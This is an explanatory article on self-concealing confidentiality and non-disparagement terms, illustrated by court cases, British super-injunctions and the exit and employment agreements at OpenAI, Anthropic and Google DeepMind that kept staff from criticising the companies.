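# Self-concealing contracts and how outsiders detect hidden information restrictions

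## What a self-concealing restriction is

A self-concealing restriction is a contract term or official order that forbids a person to disclose both certain information and the ban itself. Suppose an engineer leaves a company and, in return for a severance payment, signs a promise never to criticise it. The same document forbids her to tell anyone that she signed it. A year later, a journalist asks her whether the company's products are safe. She may not criticise them or explain that a contract prevents her from doing so. If she declines to comment, the journalist cannot tell whether she has no complaints or is forbidden to voice them.

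Terms of this kind appear in severance agreements, legal settlements and business negotiations, and courts and governments impose bans with the same structure. OpenAI's exit papers included such a term until 2024, which drew people who worry about AI safety to a fairly obscure area of contract law. Employees are often the only people who can see how an AI developer handles risk, so it matters whether outsiders can infer anything from their silence.

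### Secret information, secret terms, secret existence

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that requires a party to keep specified information secret. The simplest kind covers only that information, so someone who has signed one can say so. The listener then knows that something is being kept secret and roughly where to look for it.

Parties can go further and make the terms of their agreement secret. In a case before the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2002), a plaintiff wanted to know how another woman's lawsuit against the firm JB Hanauer had ended. The other woman's lawyer wrote to the court that she had entered into a confidentiality agreement with the firm and could not disclose its terms. The plaintiff still knew that a settlement existed and who had signed it, and had a motion pending to compel its disclosure.

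If the agreement had also covered its own existence, the letter itself might have been a breach. An agreement is self-concealing only if it reaches this furthest degree of secrecy. *What is a confidentiality clause or agreement?*, from the British public-information site Legal Choices, lists among the ordinary uses of such clauses stopping a person from disclosing the details of a settlement or that it took place. English courts have an equivalent, the super-injunction. A committee under the senior judge Lord Neuberger defined it, in *Committee Reports Findings on “Super-injunctions”* (2011), as a temporary order that bars a person from publishing the private information and from telling others that the order and the proceedings exist.

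In a contract, the step from secret terms to secret existence takes very few words. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, collected 607 NDAs from search engines and from the US securities regulator's database of company filings, in order to train software to read contracts. By comparing the documents they drew up 17 statements about what an NDA may provide. Most concern housekeeping, such as copying documents or returning them. One is "Receiving Party shall not disclose the fact that Agreement was agreed or negotiated." (The same statement can serve as a search tool for hidden terms.)

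One agreement in the collection, reproduced on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, requires its own existence to be kept secret without having a separate clause about it. It defines "Confidential Information" as what one party discloses to the other, including the fact that negotiations are taking place and "The existence and terms of this Agreement". A later clause obliges the recipient to keep Confidential Information confidential, so the recipient may not mention the contract. Without the words "existence and" and the item about negotiations, only the contract's terms would be secret. The drafting is slightly odd, since the existence of an agreement is not something that one side disclosed to the other. A signatory who reads only the duty of confidence would not learn that it covers the contract's existence.

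Other drafters put the self-concealing restriction in its own sentence. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for AI models that includes material from *ContractNLI*, prints a clause barring the recipient from disclosing "the fact that the parties are exchanging Confidential Information and having discussions". The passage also forbids any announcement of a contemplated transaction unless both sides agree or outside securities lawyers advise in writing that disclosure is required.

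Two companies discussing a deal have good reason to keep the talks quiet until they finish. But if a lawyer copies wording that bans announcing a merger into a severance agreement, it bans telling anyone that a former employee has promised to keep quiet. Koreeda and Manning left out NDAs between employers and employees, which they considered quite different from the rest, so their collection is evidence of how commercial lawyers draft, not of how many employees have signed such terms.

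### The parts of an agreement

An invented severance agreement, cut to the bone, might run like this:

> The Employee will not disparage the Company. The Employee will not reveal the existence or contents of this Agreement. The Company will pay the Employee $50,000, and the Employee gives up all legal claims against the Company. If the Employee breaks any of these promises, the Employee will repay the full sum. The Employee may nevertheless speak to a lawyer, a tax adviser or a spouse, and may give information where the law requires it.

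The duty of silence here is a non-disparagement clause, a term that forbids criticism of a party. It often reaches further than an NDA because it can forbid true statements based entirely on public facts, whereas ordinary NDAs, including several in the *ContractNLI* collection, exempt information that is already public. In Plaintiff Magazine's *Provisions that should be prohibited in settlement agreements*, a lawyer for claimants objects to terms that stop a client from speaking badly of a defendant even when the client relies on documents filed in open court. The lawyer recalls that confidentiality clauses were unheard of in settlements in the early 1970s and says they are now routine.

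The secrecy clause then forbids the employee to disclose anything in the document, including the duty of silence itself. This further restricts what she may say about herself, but not what she may say about the company.

The money buys two things that are easy to confuse: a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, and the employee's silence. Can't Buy My Silence, a group that campaigns against the misuse of NDAs, points out that a settlement legally requires only the release, not a promise of secrecy. An employer that also wants silence may offer extra money for it, or may threaten something the employee already regards as her own, such as vested equity (shares or similar units that she has already earned).

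A Florida case shows how much force the damages term can give the promise. Patrick Snay, the former headmaster of Gulliver Preparatory School near Miami, sued for age discrimination and retaliation after the school did not renew his contract. *Daughter’s Celebratory Facebook Post Really “Sucked”*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the parties settled for $150,000: $10,000 in back wages, $60,000 in lawyers' fees and an $80,000 settlement payment. Snay promised not to disclose "any information whatsoever regarding the existence or terms of this Agreement", and would lose his own part of the money if he did.

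He and his wife then tried to decide what to tell their teenage daughter, who knew about the mediation and, by his account, had suffered retaliation at the school herself. He told her that the case had settled and that they were happy with the result. She announced the victory to about 1,200 Facebook friends, many of them connected with the school, and the school withheld the $80,000.

The trial court found no breach, but the appeal court reversed that ruling in February 2014, as Clancy recounts in a University of Richmond law journal. Clancy treats the Facebook post as part of the breach. Goldman's blog gives a more literal and more convincing reading of the contract, in which Snay broke it when he told his daughter "that it was settled" and the post was only evidence that he had. By his own account, Snay didn't tell her the amount. He lost the money because the contract kept even the settlement's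 "existence" confidential, and Ehrlich (2014) drew that lesson for other claimants in *Appellate Reports and cases in brief*.

A breach does not always forfeit the payment. In *Duchy Farm Kennels v Steels*, an English case reported by the law firm Duane Morris (2020), an employer had agreed to pay a former employee by instalments, and both sides had agreed to keep "the fact of and the terms of the agreement" strictly confidential. The employee had also warranted that he had not already told anyone. The High Court held that the employer could not stop paying because of a breach unless confidentiality was a condition of the deal. Snay's contract, by contrast, spelled out the forfeiture. The two cases come from different legal systems, so the comparison is loose, but in both, whether a breach forfeited the payment depended on the contract's wording.

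Carve-outs are exceptions written into a secrecy term. Snay's contract had them for his lawyers, his other professional advisers and his wife, but not for his daughter. Other carve-outs let a party answer a court order, often on condition that they first warn the other side so that it can object. Some only repeat what the law already guarantees. According to Legal Choices, no such clause can stop people from reporting a crime to the police or from giving information to certain regulators as a whistleblower. A signatory may not know that, and it is hard for her to get informal advice about an agreement she cannot show to colleagues. The result is a chilling effect, in which fear of legal consequences keeps people silent even about things they may lawfully say.

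### What hiding the ban adds

A secrecy clause does further damage when it is added to a promise not to criticise. The promise alone suppresses the criticism, but the clause also changes what everybody else can infer.

Suppose twenty people leave a company and twelve of them sign the agreement. Half of those who sign and half of those who don't think the company is careless, and the four critics who didn't sign all speak up. An outsider who knows about the agreement excludes the twelve signatories and counts four critics among eight people, which is the true proportion. An outsider who doesn't know about it counts four among twenty and concludes that most leavers are content. In practice, knowing about the agreement would not give exactly the right answer, because signatories will not be a random sample (the angriest may refuse the money), but it would keep the outsider from treating the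 signatories' silence as approval.

Signatories lose out too, because they cannot compare terms with one another. The nearest evidence comes from university libraries, whose contracts with journal publishers often keep the price secret. Samberg's *Confidentiality of Agreement, Nondisclosure of Business Terms* cites a 2014 study in which Bergstrom and three co-authors obtained those prices through freedom-of-information requests. Universities were paying widely different amounts for the same journals, and enrolment and the number of doctorates did not explain the gaps. The researchers suggested that some libraries may not have known they could get a better deal. This is only an analogy, since libraries are not employees. The libraries at least knew that other libraries had contracts, but a departing employee under a self-concealing term may not know that any colleague received the same document,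 or that one of them refused to sign and got the terms changed.

Job candidates face a similar problem. An offer that includes shares is worth less if the company will later make those shares conditional on lifelong silence, but candidates cannot account for this term when no former employee may mention it.

Secrecy also limits who can challenge the term. In the New Jersey case, someone outside the settlement could ask a court to open it because its existence was known. When the term's existence is secret, only the company and the signatories can challenge it, and the signatories have the most to lose by doing so.

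A British super-injunction offers the closest look at what such a restriction does over time. In early 2022 someone working for the government mistakenly released the details of more than 33,000 people who had applied to move to Britain from Afghanistan. On 1 September 2023 a judge granted a super-injunction that bound everyone, for fear that the Taliban would use the data to find and kill people. The High Court's press summary of *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) describes what followed. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, found that the order completely shut down the ordinary mechanisms of democratic accountability and so created a "scrutiny vacuum". The government meanwhile planned, in secret, to relocate about 20,000 people at a cost of several billion pounds. He ordered an end to the injunction in 2024, but the Court of Appeal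 restored it. It ended in July 2025, after an internal review by a retired civil servant concluded that the Taliban having the dataset was unlikely to change much for the people in it.

This does not show that secrecy made the original risk assessment wrong, or that publication in 2023 would have been safe. But the ban had unusually good supervision. Media organisations took part in private hearings, specially appointed lawyers argued their side in the hearings they could not attend, and a judge reviewed the order repeatedly. It still lasted nearly two years. A severance agreement has no such supervision and may have no end date.

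### Contract and state

A state ban can also carry heavier penalties than those faced by Snay, who risked only his settlement money. The High Court's 2026 order in *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others*, a later order in the Afghan case, opens with a warning that anyone who knows of it and disobeys may be jailed, fined or have their assets seized.

The law treats contractual and state bans differently because a signatory has agreed to the contractual ban. Courts therefore presume that the signatory should keep that promise, then ask whether some public policy outweighs it. A state ban binds people who never agreed to it, so the government has to justify it against the right to free expression.

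### The ordinary reasons for secrecy

Most secrecy in contracts has a legitimate purpose. Companies share designs, source code and customer lists with suppliers and staff, and could hardly do so if the recipients were free to pass them on. People who settle a harassment complaint may want to keep their names private. Even Can't Buy My Silence, which opposes NDAs, approves of a one-way promise that stops the other side from naming the complainant but leaves the complainant free to speak. None of these uses requires anyone to hide that an agreement exists.

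Some purposes require hiding the restriction itself, at least for a while. *Super injunctions* (2011), an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, likens the super-injunction to the orders against tipping off that are familiar in commercial cases, where a fraudster who hears that a court is about to freeze his accounts will empty them. Investigators and companies in merger talks have the same need for secrecy. In each case the need eventually ends, such as when the accounts are frozen or the deal is public. Lord Neuberger's committee said that by 2011 English courts were granting super-injunctions only for very short periods, and only where openness would defeat the order's purpose. It knew of two since January 2010. One had lasted seven days, and a court had set the other aside on appeal.

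Employers also want secrecy because a company that pays one departing employee generously does not want others to ask for the same. This is a fair commercial interest, and journal publishers have the same one when they hide what each library pays. Samberg advises libraries that cannot avoid a secrecy clause to limit it to the price, with exceptions for legal demands. An employer could likewise keep the severance figure secret while leaving the former employee free to say that she has signed a promise not to criticise.

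## Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, let departing employees keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to disparage the company. A secrecy clause barred them from telling anyone about the promise. The arrangement stayed hidden until May of that year, when Piper (2024) described the exit papers in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. A few weeks later Anthropic, a rival AI developer, acknowledged that its own severance agreements had routinely banned criticism, and a former employee confirmed signing a secret one.

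### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

In early 2024 OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion, and its employees often expected most of their pay to come from equity. They received it as holding company units that vested on a schedule. Vox found in a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that employees tended to think of vested units as theirs, like salary already in the bank.

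The holding company's incorporation papers made that assumption unsafe. Under them, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units. An OpenAI employee who came across this condition had little reason to worry about it, since a general release ordinarily only gives up legal claims.

Employees received the release when they left. A letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, told departing employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Besides a waiver of claims, the document contained a non-disparagement clause, a secrecy clause, a non-solicitation clause (typically a promise not to lure away staff or customers), a ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships, and an agreement to settle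 disputes before a private arbitrator instead of in court. The only payment the contract listed for these promises was equity the employee had already earned.

The damages clause made a signatory liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if she broke the promises about secrecy or disparagement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post that reproduces the clause, points out that this liability had no upper limit. Piper reported that a signatory could also lose her equity for a breach, so signing did not fully protect the equity she would have risked by refusing.

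Sixty days is enough time to find a lawyer, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's exit documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week and learned by email that the release had to be signed within seven days. A second asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity", adding that the company was only following the rules. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, disagreed, telling Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

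Most people signed. One who declined and went to a lawyer received a second set of papers, in which OpenAI threatened to bar him from future tender offers if he did not sign, instead of threatening to cancel his units. Tender offers are occasional sales that a private company arranges so that staff can turn their shares into cash. He would still have owned his units, but with no public market for them, he might never have been able to sell them. The incorporation papers gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer, and also let it cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

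OpenAI barred departing employees from criticizing it before it threatened their equity. Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. But in a comment under the canaries post, someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was a non-profit with no equity to give employees, described an exit agreement that already banned disparagement and required the ban to be kept secret.

It is harder to establish how much criticism the threat prevented. The canaries post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. One of them, a former employee who went on to work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected any of their decisions. They had assumed that the clause could not possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had held back slightly because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who keeps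 agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. This is one person's recollection, and they had already sold all their OpenAI equity. But it suggests that the clause restrained some people more through their sense of honour than through fear of losing money, and that releasing the equity would not by itself have freed them to speak.

### What the secrecy clause covered

Piper wrote that even acknowledging the NDA's existence would violate it, but the clause at first appears narrower. It requires the employee to "now and forever keep the terms and monetary settlement amount of this Agreement" confidential and not to disclose them directly or indirectly. It does not include the word "existence", which was in Patrick Snay's agreement and cost him his settlement.

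Read literally, the clause allowed a former employee to say "I signed an exit agreement with OpenAI", but not that the agreement stopped her from criticising the company, because the ban on criticism was one of the agreement's terms. The secrecy clause was also a term, so she could not disclose that either. Piper's sentence is therefore correct if "the NDA" means the secrecy clause, but slightly overstates the restriction if it means the whole document.

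The gap hardly mattered in practice. A listener who heard that somebody had signed a "general release" would have assumed it waived legal claims, and would not have learned that it banned criticism. The word "indirectly" also made it risky to hint at the ban, for example by citing a contract as the reason for not answering a question. Signatories seem to have read the clause strictly. The METR employee called the document "the secret general release", and the employee from 2017 believed they couldn't even reveal that the ban had once existed. Vox published three versions of the exit papers, so the wording may have differed for some departing employees, but the clause did conceal the ban on criticism, the fact outsiders most needed to know.

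The ban on criticism also differs from how it was reported. Piper described a lifelong prohibition on criticising OpenAI, but the contract forbids disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A dry technical paper on an OpenAI model's flaws might be allowed, but an angry interview would not be. The clause does not exempt true statements. The canaries post initially interpreted the separate ban on interference as covering anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. The post later added his objection and expressed uncertainty about whether he was wrong.

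This uncertainty helped OpenAI, whether or not anyone intended it. Signatories could not ask former colleagues what the agreement prohibited, and cautious ones would have avoided anything that came close to a breach.

### How the terms became public

In mid-May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than humans, resigned in the same week. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left with a friendly message. Jan Leike wrote only "I resigned" and explained several days later that he thought the company had drifted away from a culture of safety. In the meantime, according to Piper, some outsiders speculated that the two had been forced out, and others that they were protesting against a dangerous secret project. No former employee was saying anything that could settle the question, and her article of 17 May explained why.

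A weakness of self-concealing contracts is that their secrecy clauses bind only the people who sign them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, quit OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He refused to sign the exit agreement, so he was free to confirm publicly that he had given up his equity by refusing. Piper gave no figure but wrote that the equity would probably have turned out to be "a huge sum of money".

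After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the reply was "This statement reflects reality." Both accounts can be true. OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's equity, but Kokotajlo and everyone who signed had to decide on the basis of documents stating that it would.

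The documents in the second Vox report also came from former employees, including the man who had declined to sign the first agreement he was sent. The exposure looks rather lucky, because it depended on a few people willing to risk most of their savings and on a journalist finding them. Current employees could not have raised the alarm, because many of them did not know what the release would contain until they resigned.

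### Who knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the company had never clawed any back. He wrote that the exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling it, and said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. In a message to staff, Kwon wrote that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted.

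Four days later Vox published the signatures. Kwon and Yoon had signed the letter that set the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release with the secrecy and non-disparagement clauses. The three signatures on the last page of the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, were all Altman's. Those papers contained both the 60-day rule and the discretion over tender offers.

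Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know, but his signature can't prove that, since chief executives sign long corporate documents drafted by lawyers and some don't read every page. Kwon's position is more awkward because the condition appeared in plain English in a short letter, above his name. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not address the question. Whether Altman had been careless or untruthful made little difference to the people who signed the exit agreements, but it matters more to outsiders who have to decide how far to trust a company's description of its own contracts.

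Altman's assurance was also incomplete, because he promised that OpenAI would not take away vested units but said nothing about excluding people from tender offers. When Vox raised this about people who refused to sign, a spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect that to change. The answer did not address people who refused to sign.

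### The release emails

On 22 May OpenAI went further, announcing that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. It said it would notify the former employees it was releasing.

The exception for mutual promises may have left some of the people with the most to tell still bound to silence, because such promises are usually negotiated and a senior person with a lawyer is the most likely to get one. Outsiders had no way to find out who these people were.

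The emails that followed varied in wording, as former employees discovered when they compared them under the canaries post. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". The employee from 2017 had received another, which only released the recipient from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". The METR employee described an email that released the recipient from those two provisions in the general release and stated that OpenAI did not intend to enforce them in any other document.

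The first two versions differ in scope and firmness. A statement that a company does not intend to enforce an agreement covers every clause, including the secrecy clause, but the company can change its intention. A release is a firmer commitment, but this one covered only two clauses and left the secrecy clause in place.

The 2017 employee noticed this. They wanted to announce that OpenAI had freed them to criticise it, but the secrecy clause still forbade them to acknowledge that a ban had ever existed. Even saying "I used to be under a non-disparagement agreement" would have been a breach. So they said nothing in public and asked the personnel department in writing for permission, which it gave. They conceded that they might have been unusually pedantic, and mentioned the episode in case others were holding back for the same reason.

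Public reports are an unreliable way to count how many former OpenAI staff were free to speak. When the canaries post appeared, only five people had publicly reported a release, out of the 500 or more who may have signed. Those figures are equally consistent with OpenAI having written to almost nobody and with it having written to everybody, if most recipients either didn't care to announce it or believed they still couldn't. The post proposes that former staff who are under no ban should say so. This partly avoids the problem, because people who never signed have no secrecy clause to break.

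The METR employee also questioned whether a release emailed by the personnel department binds OpenAI, since the original agreement could be changed only by a document that both sides had signed, and an email carries one signature at most. That is a question of contract law for later.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter known as Right to Warn. Thirteen people signed it, most of them current and former OpenAI staff. They asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports the letter's central charge, that the leading companies stifle criticism and oversight. The signatories also accused OpenAI in particular of hardball tactics,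 including the non-disparagement agreements, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A complaint to the US securities regulator followed in July.

The letter's signatories demanded more than OpenAI had conceded in May, when it dropped a clause. They wanted protection for people who report a danger, which the law does not always provide, because a company can expose the public to serious risk without breaking any rule.

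### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that he was confident Anthropic had used exit agreements similar to OpenAI's. Many people who followed the OpenAI story had assumed that Anthropic was different, because former OpenAI staff had founded it and it presented itself as the more cautious company. Habryka relied on private information that he could not share. He said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company or tell anyone about the promise. He added that he knew of no threat to vested equity.

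A claim of this kind is almost impossible for a reader to check, because the alleged agreements keep the evidence secret, and "at least one employee" could mean one or a hundred. The claim gained weight when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied publicly that the company had historically included standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had begun removing them on 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

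McCandlish added in brackets that the company regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Most of the argument that followed was about the word "unclear". Habryka asked whether the statement was simply a lie. He wrote that the agreements he had seen were not ambiguous at all and clearly prohibited any mention of the non-disparagement clause. A former employee then confirmed that their own agreement had very explicitly barred them from discussing its existence or its terms.

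This former employee, who had left in mid-2022, is the best witness in the episode because Anthropic had by then released them from the agreement, so they could describe it, and they were not hostile to the company. They did not think Anthropic had behaved especially badly, and they suspected that McCandlish might not have known such wording existed. They had no clear evidence that anyone else had signed the same thing, but they did not believe they were the person Habryka had in mind, and if they were right, at least two people had signed such agreements.

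Anthropic's next statement dropped the claim about unclear wording. The company did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, but said that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one, whatever the document said. It would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Habryka was right on the narrow point, since at least one agreement had explicitly required its existence to be kept secret and "unclear" was a poor description of it.

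Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people signed the agreement. Employers normally offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so many departing employees would never have seen it, and one person who left in mid-2023 reported that Anthropic had not offered it to them. A current employee found no such terms in their own employment contract. Another participant pointed out that this proves little, since OpenAI's clause appeared only in its exit paperwork and its current staff would not have found it in their contracts either.

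Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic had started changing its agreements on 1 June, two weeks after the first Vox article, but told the public only when Habryka forced it to. In the meantime, outsiders comparing the two companies treated the silence of Anthropic's former staff as stronger evidence than it was.

### How far the two cases resemble each other

Anthropic's terms did less harm to the people who signed them. OpenAI threatened to take away something employees already had, whereas a severance package is extra money, usually a few weeks' or months' salary. An employee who wants to remain free to speak can turn it down and still receive everything her contract entitled her to. OpenAI also routinely gave departing employees its papers with deadlines that discouraged them from getting advice. Nothing comparable has emerged about Anthropic.

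The exit agreements look more alike to an outsider trying to interpret a former employee's silence. The silence alone doesn't show whether she agreed to it in exchange for three months' pay or under threat.

The main defence of Anthropic, made by a startup founder in the same discussion, is that both clauses are standard. Two severance letter templates, one from a well-known investor's personnel department and one from a leading Silicon Valley law firm, each contained a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause, as did the first three templates found in a web search. The founder also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of startups use a non-disparagement clause and 80 to 90 per cent use a confidentiality clause.

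Companies usually want to keep severance figures from other staff, and they also have an ordinary motive for banning criticism. A dismissed employee often does not know the full reasons for the dismissal, and the company cannot give its side without risking a lawsuit or revealing confidential details about other staff. The founder thought that an employee who minded the secrecy could have asked for an exception allowing her to mention the non-disparagement clause, and would probably have got it.

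Five templates are too few to show how common the clauses are, and a language model's guess about percentages is very weak evidence. But the templates do support a quite persuasive explanation of how the clauses could get into a contract without anyone at Anthropic wishing to hide safety problems. Lawyers reuse documents, and a young company that needs a severance letter will take the one its law firm sends.

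The defence only partly explains the Anthropic agreement. The law firm's template keeps the negotiations and "the terms and contents" of the letter confidential. That is close to OpenAI's wording, and it conceals the ban on criticism in the same indirect way. But the former Anthropic employee's agreement explicitly covered its own existence, so either the company's lawyers started from a stricter template or somebody tightened it. One participant in the discussion thought the judgement should depend on the clause's history. They considered it a mild failing if the clause came with the lawyer's first draft and no employee ever challenged it, but a serious one if Anthropic's leaders had asked for it or had refused to remove it when a departing employee objected. No public information shows which was the case.

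If the founder's picture of the industry is accurate, conclusions drawn from the silence of former employees are less reliable. Most technology companies would be using the same papers, without anyone having decided to conceal anything.

### What the companies promise in 2026

Anthropic has since written its position into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the public document on how it manages the risks of its models. In the July 2026 version, the company commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not prevent anyone from raising those concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

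This commitment directly addresses concealment, because a former employee under such a clause may say that she has signed it, and her listeners can take that into account. Anthropic can still buy silence on other subjects, and the boundary will not always be obvious. A former employee who thinks the company misled its investors or treated a colleague badly may not be raising a "safety concern", even if outsiders could learn something from the episode about how the company handles risk. Anthropic can also amend the commitment. Changes need the approval of its board, after consultation with a trust that has a say in its governance, and the company promises to publish them by the day they take effect. A reader who checks the policy now and then would at least notice if the commitment were removed.

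The main text of the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January does not mention non-disparagement clauses, so the company's promise to leave them out of standard exit papers still rests on the statements of May 2024. The policy covers reporting, and it allows staff to take concerns to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling the company first. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, rates the policy the most comprehensive of its kind among the leading developers.

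Journalists and campaign groups are not outside authorities. The policy classes unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, such as leaks to the media, as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union notes that the law there may protect a public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when a regulator has failed to act or the danger is imminent. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

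These ordinary confidentiality duties may always have mattered more than the clause that caused the scandal, as the METR employee thought in 2024. Almost anything a researcher learns inside a company is already confidential, so a ban on criticism adds little. The employee also pointed to pressures that appear in no contract, such as the risk that a company will collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

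In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they were accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers said that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended it, according to *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026). The policy's published wording protects reports to outside authorities, which a private safety organisation does not appear to be, so it probably would not have covered them. OpenAI publishes the rule it accused them of breaking, so outsiders can take it into account when its staff decline to talk.

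## The lifetime criticism ban in Google DeepMind contracts

In the same autumn a dispute broke out at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. Some of its British staff had employment contracts that forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Nobody has reported a clause forbidding them to mention this ban. The ban still stayed out of public view, apparently because many of the staff who signed the contracts hadn't noticed it.

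### From one resignation to a protest

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI systems for routing power through electricity grids. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Google's military work turned her against the company. She objected to Project Nimbus, a contract that gives Israel's military access to Google's AI tools, and then to a classified agreement with the Pentagon that Google announced in April 2026. She stopped working the day after the announcement, taking a mix of sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

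She also spoke to the BBC. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), she said her contract in principle banned her from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to disregard it. She knew Google might take legal action. In a later interview for Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she said the risk was worth taking and encouraged others to take it, arguing that the limits employees perceive are not always the real ones.

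Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar terms. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), dozens of them joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some openly criticised the clause and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Washington Post reported the protest on 3 November.

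Nearly all the public evidence about the clause comes from that report and from Liguori. The Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The press called the ban a lifetime ban because the contract applied it after employment ended and set no expiry date. The contract is good evidence of what one employee signed, but the claim that other employees' contracts have similar terms relies on staff accounts. Google's reply does make it hard to doubt that the clause was used more widely.

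### Google's answers

A Google executive told employees that the company does not apply the restriction to people who have left. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the part of its contracts for new hires that extended the ban after employment ended. The company also said that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and that staff could raise concerns through internal channels.

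The staff want Google to amend their existing contracts. If a clause stays in place, a company can change its mind about it, and someone who resigns in 2030 would be relying on what an executive told staff in 2026. English courts can hold a company to a promise of this kind if someone has acted on it, but the company can often withdraw it for the future by giving notice. Former OpenAI staff faced similar uncertainty when the company told them by email that it did not intend to enforce their exit agreements.

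Neither of Google's answers helps current employees much. The executive's assurance covers former staff, and the new contracts drop only the part of the ban that outlasts employment, so new employees presumably still promise not to criticise Google in public while they work there. Most employers expect that much loyalty, whether or not it is written down, and a company can reasonably object to current staff attacking it in the press. But under the new terms, a researcher who wants to criticise Google freely has to resign first, as Liguori did.

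One of the anonymous employees told the Post that "if it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Wilkins (2026) builds *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* around this remark. The suspicion is fair, but it's also possible that a lawyer put the clause in a template years ago and nobody at Google has looked at it since. Anthropic's supporters defended its severance letters in roughly this way. That explanation gets weaker the longer Google leaves the contracts unchanged, because it now knows what they contain and could send everyone who signed one a short amendment.

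The amendment would let people criticise Google, but they still could not reveal everything they know. If Google deleted the ban on criticism, a former researcher could say she thought its safety testing was poor, but the ordinary duty of confidence would still cover unpublished test results. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* blurs this distinction by calling the disputed term an NDA.

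### How the ban stayed out of sight

Outsiders had wondered whether DeepMind used anything similar to OpenAI's exit terms since those became public in 2024. The clause was in DeepMind employees' own files. According to Wilkins, many had signed it as a condition of getting the job. Someone accepting a job at a famous laboratory has little reason to study what the contract says about criticising it after leaving.

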